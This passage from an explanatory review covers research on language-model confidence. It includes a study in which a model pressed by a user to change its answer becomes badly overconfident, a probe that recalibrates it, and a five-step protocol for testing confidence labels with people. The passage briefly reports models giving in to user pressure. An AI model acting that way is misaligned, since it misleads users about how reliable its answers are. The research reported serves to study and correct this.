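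On exam questions with cues, the score rose by about 35 points. For more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different gas mixture, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In two of the four collections with such changes, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from better reasoning. For cues against an option, the score rose only from 53 to 57 percent. The training typically changed the models' own accuracy by no more than 1 or 2 points.

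No people took part in this study, and the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study gained much less from explanations than language models did. People may find a plain admission that the model gave in to the user easier to use than most explanations, but this would need testing. Users would also have to spend time reading the reasoning.

### Keeping confidence accurate when a user objects

When a user doubts an answer and asks the model whether it is sure, the model's confidence can become less reliable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this with trivia questions in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. After the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered, they sent it a message pressing it to change its mind. The model became far too confident, which raised its calibration error from 6.4 to 26.4 percentage points, based on the probabilities it gave to its own words. When the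 researchers had the model state its confidence instead, the error rose from 22.0 to 41.7 points.

Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a probe, a small network that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. For each turn of the conversation, they sort the answers into groups by the model's original confidence and work out what share of each group is correct. They then train the probe to match those shares:

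Training error = average of (share correct in the group − probe's confidence)²

With the probe, calibration error was 5.0 points on the first turn and 2.3 on the second. The Brier score, which also reflects discrimination, improved less, from 0.222 to 0.200 over all turns. So the evidence that this remedy improves calibration is stronger than the evidence that it improves discrimination.

The researchers didn't test the probe with people either. They took the objections from a prepared set of messages, and no user saw the resulting confidence. The probe also doesn't change the model's statements about its confidence, so a developer would have to display the number separately, and users could misread it the way the people in the interviews did. The probe requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies often don't provide, and it gives one number for a response that may contain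 several claims.

### How to test a remedy

Suppose a developer wants to know whether confidence labels would improve people's estimates. The test could go like this:

1. Fix the prediction target. Participants give the chance that an answer is correct, and the developer decides in advance how much the Brier score must improve to justify the extra reading time. The labels fail if trust ratings change but the score doesn't improve by that much.

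2. Include cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. The labels fail if estimates fall as much for right answers as for wrong ones, because a general warning could do the same. They also fail if people get better at catching errors but reject so many right answers that their decisions get worse overall.

3. Keep a control group. One group sees no labels, and another sees the same labels shuffled at random among the answers. The labels fail if either group improves as much as the people with the real ones. If the shuffled labels work equally well, people are responding to the presence of labels and not to the information in them.

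4. Score unseen cases. The developer sets the thresholds for "high" and "low" confidence on one set of questions and tests people on another. The labels fail if they help only on the first set. They can stay on screen during this test, because users would always have them, but a training course or a feedback exercise should be over before the test begins.

5. Retest after a delay, perhaps a month of ordinary use. The developer has to measure the model's accuracy again as well. The labels fail if the improvement has disappeared, for instance because people have stopped reading them, or if people still follow them after an update has made them inaccurate.
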